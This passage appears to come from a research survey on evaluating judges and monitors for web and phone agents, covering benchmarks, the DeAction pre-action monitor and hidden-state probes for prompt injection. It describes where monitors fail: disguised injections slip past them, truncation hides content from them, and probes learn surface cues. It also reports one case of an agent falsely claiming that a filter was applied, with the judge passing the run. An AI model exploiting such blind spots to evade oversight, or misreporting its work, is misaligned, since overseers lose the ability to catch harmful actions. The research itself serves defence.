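Most research on these inputs concerns judges of task success. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 web-agent trajectories, each labelled by one of six experts for success, side effects and repetition. Language models then judged the same three things. In one test, GPT-4o mini received the final page as a screenshot, an accessibility tree, both or neither.

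Here, precision is the share of the judge's "successful" verdicts that match the human labels, and recall is the share of successful runs that the judge recognised. The side-effects columns work the same way.

| Final page | Success: precision | Success: recall | Success: F1 | Side effects: precision | Side effects: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% | 70.8 | 6.6% | 31.9% |
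| Tree | 61.5% | 86.1% | 71.7 | 7.2% | 70.8% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% | 70.6 | 6.5% | 31.9% |
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% | 66.7 | 7.2% | 76.4% |

Lù and colleagues conclude that the extra information in the "both" condition distracts the judge, but the evidence for this is weak. Compared with the screenshot alone, precision fell by 2.4 points, while recall rose by 3.4 points and F1 hardly changed.

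The comparison also covered three other models. The tree gave higher recall than the screenshot with all four, by 2.8 to 7.8 points. The screenshot gave higher precision with three, though by only 0.2 points in one case, and the tree gave higher precision with GPT-4o. So the recall result looks more dependable than the precision result. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current models may use the two views differently.

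*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models as judges on 931 phone-agent trajectories and found that the tree made little difference. Adding trees to three screenshots changed GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 87.3% to 86.9% and Qwen2.5-VL's from 84.0% to 84.3%. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9% overall, depending on the model and the design of the judge.

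The number of screenshots mattered more. GPT-5-mini reached 83.8% accuracy with only the final screenshot and 90.8% with 48 small ones from the whole run. With 192 even smaller screenshots totaling the same number of pixels as the 48, accuracy fell to 86.7%. Resizing can therefore remove evidence from what a judge sees, just as it can for an agent.

Screenshots also miss some outcomes. Wang and colleagues examined 48 trajectories that at least four of five judge designs misjudged with GPT-5-mini. In seven of them, the agent had changed something that the screenshots didn't clearly show.

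### Judges that inspect the application

A judge can look for such changes if it has access to the application. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replays an agent's recorded actions to restore the final state, then lets the judge interact with it. Across tasks on documents, files, databases and web research, access to tools raised GPT-5-mini's average F1 from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3.

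The best view depended on the application. For presentations, the tree did about as well as the tree and screenshot together. Screenshots worked best for word-processor documents, and the two together worked best for spreadsheets. Each application had only 24 to 42 trajectories, so these results are weak evidence for choosing a view.

Inspecting the final state would reveal the insurance plan in the basket, but not the label that the agent read three steps earlier. It also works only if the software can restore that state. Shi and colleagues left out office tasks with unstable screens, but an advertisement on a live shop page may be gone before the judge inspects the page.

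The trees in AJ-Bench can also be too long for the judge, in which case the software passes on only the first part and adds a warning. The judge's instructions forbid any assumption about the missing part and suggest interacting with the application or opening an earlier step. Shi and colleagues don't report how often trees were cut off or whether this affected the verdicts.

Unless a warning marks the truncation, a judge can't tell a page that has no returns notice from a tree that was cut off before the notice. Truncation can also show the agent and the monitor different content when they are supposed to see the same thing. If the agent's limit is 30,000 tokens and the monitor's is 10,000, a label at token 15,000 reaches the agent but not the monitor.

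### A successful task can include an attack

If the user asked for a lamp and the lamp is in the basket, a judge of task success may approve the run even if the basket also contains insurance the user didn't ask for. An agent can also ignore an injection and then fail the task because it can't find the right button. Task success and resistance to attack are therefore separate measures, and a judge may be much better at assessing one than the other.

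The side-effects question in AgentRewardBench, whether the agent took unnecessary actions that could have unintended consequences, is closer to attack detection. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, about 7% of alarms were correct in every condition, even though it raised more than twice as many when it received neither view as when it received a screenshot.

Side effects are rare, which probably explains some of the difference from the success scores. But although this judge could recognise most successful runs, it would not be a reliable alarm for side effects.

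The human labels are also limited because annotators for both benchmarks mainly reviewed screenshots, actions and the agent's reasoning, although those for AgentRewardBench could open the trees when the screenshots weren't enough. Annotators could easily have labelled an action caused by hidden text as an ordinary mistake, so a judge's high agreement with their labels doesn't show that it can find hidden causes.

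### Extracting evidence before judging

Another option is to convert screenshots into written evidence before judging them. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) used this method to check whether agents' answers rested on what the agents had seen. In one example, an agent reported that the health site WebMD recognises burnout as a medical condition, but its screenshots showed only a page of loosely related search results.

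The judging process has three steps:

1. A model lists the visible text and other relevant details in the screenshots.
2. It matches this evidence to the claims in the agent's answer and to a list of things that the agent should have checked.
3. It decides whether the evidence supports each of them.

Nam and colleagues compared this process with judges that received the images directly. The table gives their agreement with people, by the length of the run:

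| Judge's input | 1–17 steps | 18–34 steps | 35–50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted evidence | 89% | 97% | 89% |
| All screenshots, shrunk | 72% | 64% | 68% |
| Groups of eight screenshots, with OCR text | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| Groups of eight screenshots | 63% | 58% | 58% |

Extraction helped at every run length. Adding OCR text to the images helped only on short runs, so extraction's benefit doesn't seem to come simply from having the words as text. Extraction may work better because it picks out relevant details and describes things like badges and layout.

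Extraction can also lose evidence that the judge needs. In one case, a product photograph supported the agent's answer, but the extracted list omitted the photograph's details, so later steps couldn't verify the answer. A reviewer who had only the list would also have wrongly concluded that the answer was unsupported.

The agents also received a "textual observation" and a screenshot at each step, but of these, the judge used only the screenshots. If the text covered parts of the page that weren't visible in the screenshot, an agent could have read a fact there that the judge would count as unsupported. Three people reviewed 27 answers that the judge had classed as lacking the required evidence, and all three agreed with the judge on 25 of them. They also worked from the screenshots and actions, so their agreement doesn't show whether the text contained the evidence.

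### Summaries of things that didn't happen

A monitor that reads a summary depends on the summarizer. One judge in AgentRewardBench received model-written summaries of how the accessibility tree changed from step to step. Its precision was 52.5%, compared with 67.7% for a judge that used the same model, Llama 3.3, but received the final tree. The two also had different instructions and scoring methods, so the summaries may explain only part of the gap.

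The agent's reasoning is another kind of summary, and it can be false. In one AgentRewardBench task, the user wanted a filter applied to a list. After several failed attempts, the agent wrote that it had succeeded, although no filter was active. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. In another task, the agent put cereal in the basket without buying it, and the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. If a log keeps only the judge's explanation, a reviewer will wrongly read that the cereal was bought.

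Removing the agent's reasoning may not help. In the phone benchmark, adding it to three screenshots raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 87.3% to 88.9%, though it didn't help Qwen. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that monitors detect more misbehaviour when they receive an agent's reasoning as well as its actions, but warn that the stated reasoning may not match how the model reached its decision. A monitor can use the reasoning as a lead, provided it checks claims like "the filter is on" against the page.

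### Checking each action before it happens

Most of these judges work after the run, too late to prevent a purchase. Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, built a monitor named DeAction that checks each action in advance. It receives the user's request, the current screenshot, the proposed action and a short summary of each earlier step. It doesn't receive the agent's reasoning. It works as follows:

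1. A quick check approves actions that are clearly part of the task, such as opening the email program to send an email.
2. For any other action, a model looks for injected instructions in the screenshot, works out what the action would do and compares the likely result with the user's request.
3. If the model rejects the action, the agent receives an explanation and proposes another. In the live tests, it could do this up to three times.

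To test detection, Ning and colleagues built MisActBench, which has 2,264 actions. People labeled 1,000 of them misaligned, meaning that the action followed an attacker's instruction, caused unintended harm or had nothing to do with the task. With GPT-5.1 Thinking, DeAction caught 76.8% of the misaligned actions, and 89.9% of its alarms were correct. Two earlier methods caught 70% to 74%, but only 56% to 61% of their alarms were correct.

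DeAction's precision would be lower in normal use. The published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 7% of the aligned actions. In the benchmark, 44% of actions were misaligned. If only one in 100 were misaligned, about one alarm in ten would be correct.

DeAction lets the agent try again after a false alarm, so its false alarms do less harm than those of a monitor that stops the agent. It cut the attack success rate from 60% to 6% for an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 42% to 4% for OpenAI's agent and from 32% to 2% for the open model OpenCUA-72B. On ordinary tasks, the agents' success rates changed by between −2.2 and +4.7 percentage points. DeAction took 7.2 seconds per step on average.

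Detection was better with summaries of earlier steps than with the earlier screenshots, and the check took 11 seconds instead of 18. A summary averaged 41 tokens, while a screenshot took more than 1,000. A summary that short has little room for what a page said. If the agent read a false condition several pages earlier, the summary may describe the click but omit the condition.

All the attacks in MisActBench appeared in the visible interface, so the results don't show how DeAction would handle an injection in an `aria-label`. It could still flag the insurance purchase, since the user never asked for insurance. But Ning and colleagues found that actions caused by injections were the easiest to detect because of their explicit cues, while the agent's own mistakes were harder. If the injection weren't visible, an attack would look more like one of those mistakes.

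Instructions visible on a page can also mislead a monitor that reads the page. In some of DeAction's errors, a well-disguised injection got past both the quick check and the search for injected instructions.

### Reading the model's internal state

As a model processes an observation, it produces long lists of numbers called *hidden states*. A *probe* is a small classifier that uses these numbers to detect some property of the input. In principle, a probe can both share the agent's view and resist the injection, because the hidden states reflect whatever reached the model, whether as text or pixels, and a simple classifier doesn't follow written instructions.

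Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, tested probes on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, using recorded tasks from Mind2Web. If *h* is the list of 107,520 numbers collected at one step, the probe's score is

*s* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and σ works as it does in MindAct's ranker. The researchers measured performance by *AUC*, the probability that a step with an injection scores higher than a clean one:

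AUC = *P*(*s*(injected) > *s*(clean)).

The probe for injections in visible banners scored 0.998, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probe for injections in the accessibility tree scored only 0.705, and catching 95% of those injections would have meant flagging about 75% of the clean steps.

The 0.998 looks like a nearly perfect detector. But every injected screenshot had a banner and the clean ones didn't, so the probe could have learned to detect banners. To check, Li and colleagues replaced the malicious text with something harmless and kept the banner's position and colour, then ran the same probe again:

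| Banner content | AUC against clean steps | AUC of malicious banners against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | not applicable |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured box without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe separated banners of scrambled characters from clean pages as well as it separated real attack banners, and it couldn't tell the two kinds of banner apart. It seems to have learned mostly to detect lettering that looked like the attack banners. In another test, harmless banners that also differed from the attack banners in colour, length and style gave an AUC of only 0.537, so the probe may not react to every notice on a page.

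In the third row, the probe usually gave malicious instructions a higher score than harmless ones, so it may have responded to something about their meaning. But the test used only five harmless wordings and 20 trajectories, and the 95% interval for that result runs from 0.585 to 0.867.

The test on the accessibility tree had a different flaw. An injection makes the model's input longer, and the researchers could compare each injected step with a clean copy of the same step. A classifier that used only the step number, the task length, the input length and the change in length scored a perfect 1.000, so it was possible to pass the test without recognising an attack. This classifier isn't a usable detector, because a deployed monitor has no clean copy to compare with.

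When Li and colleagues compared tree injections with harmless additions of roughly similar length, the probe's AUC fell to 0.355, and it scored the harmless text higher in 70% of the pairs. There is a similar reason to doubt BrowseSafe-Guard's high score on HTML.

The labels also recorded only whether an injection was present, not whether the model followed it. A probe that scored perfectly on this test would still raise an alarm on every page where the agent read an injection and ignored it.
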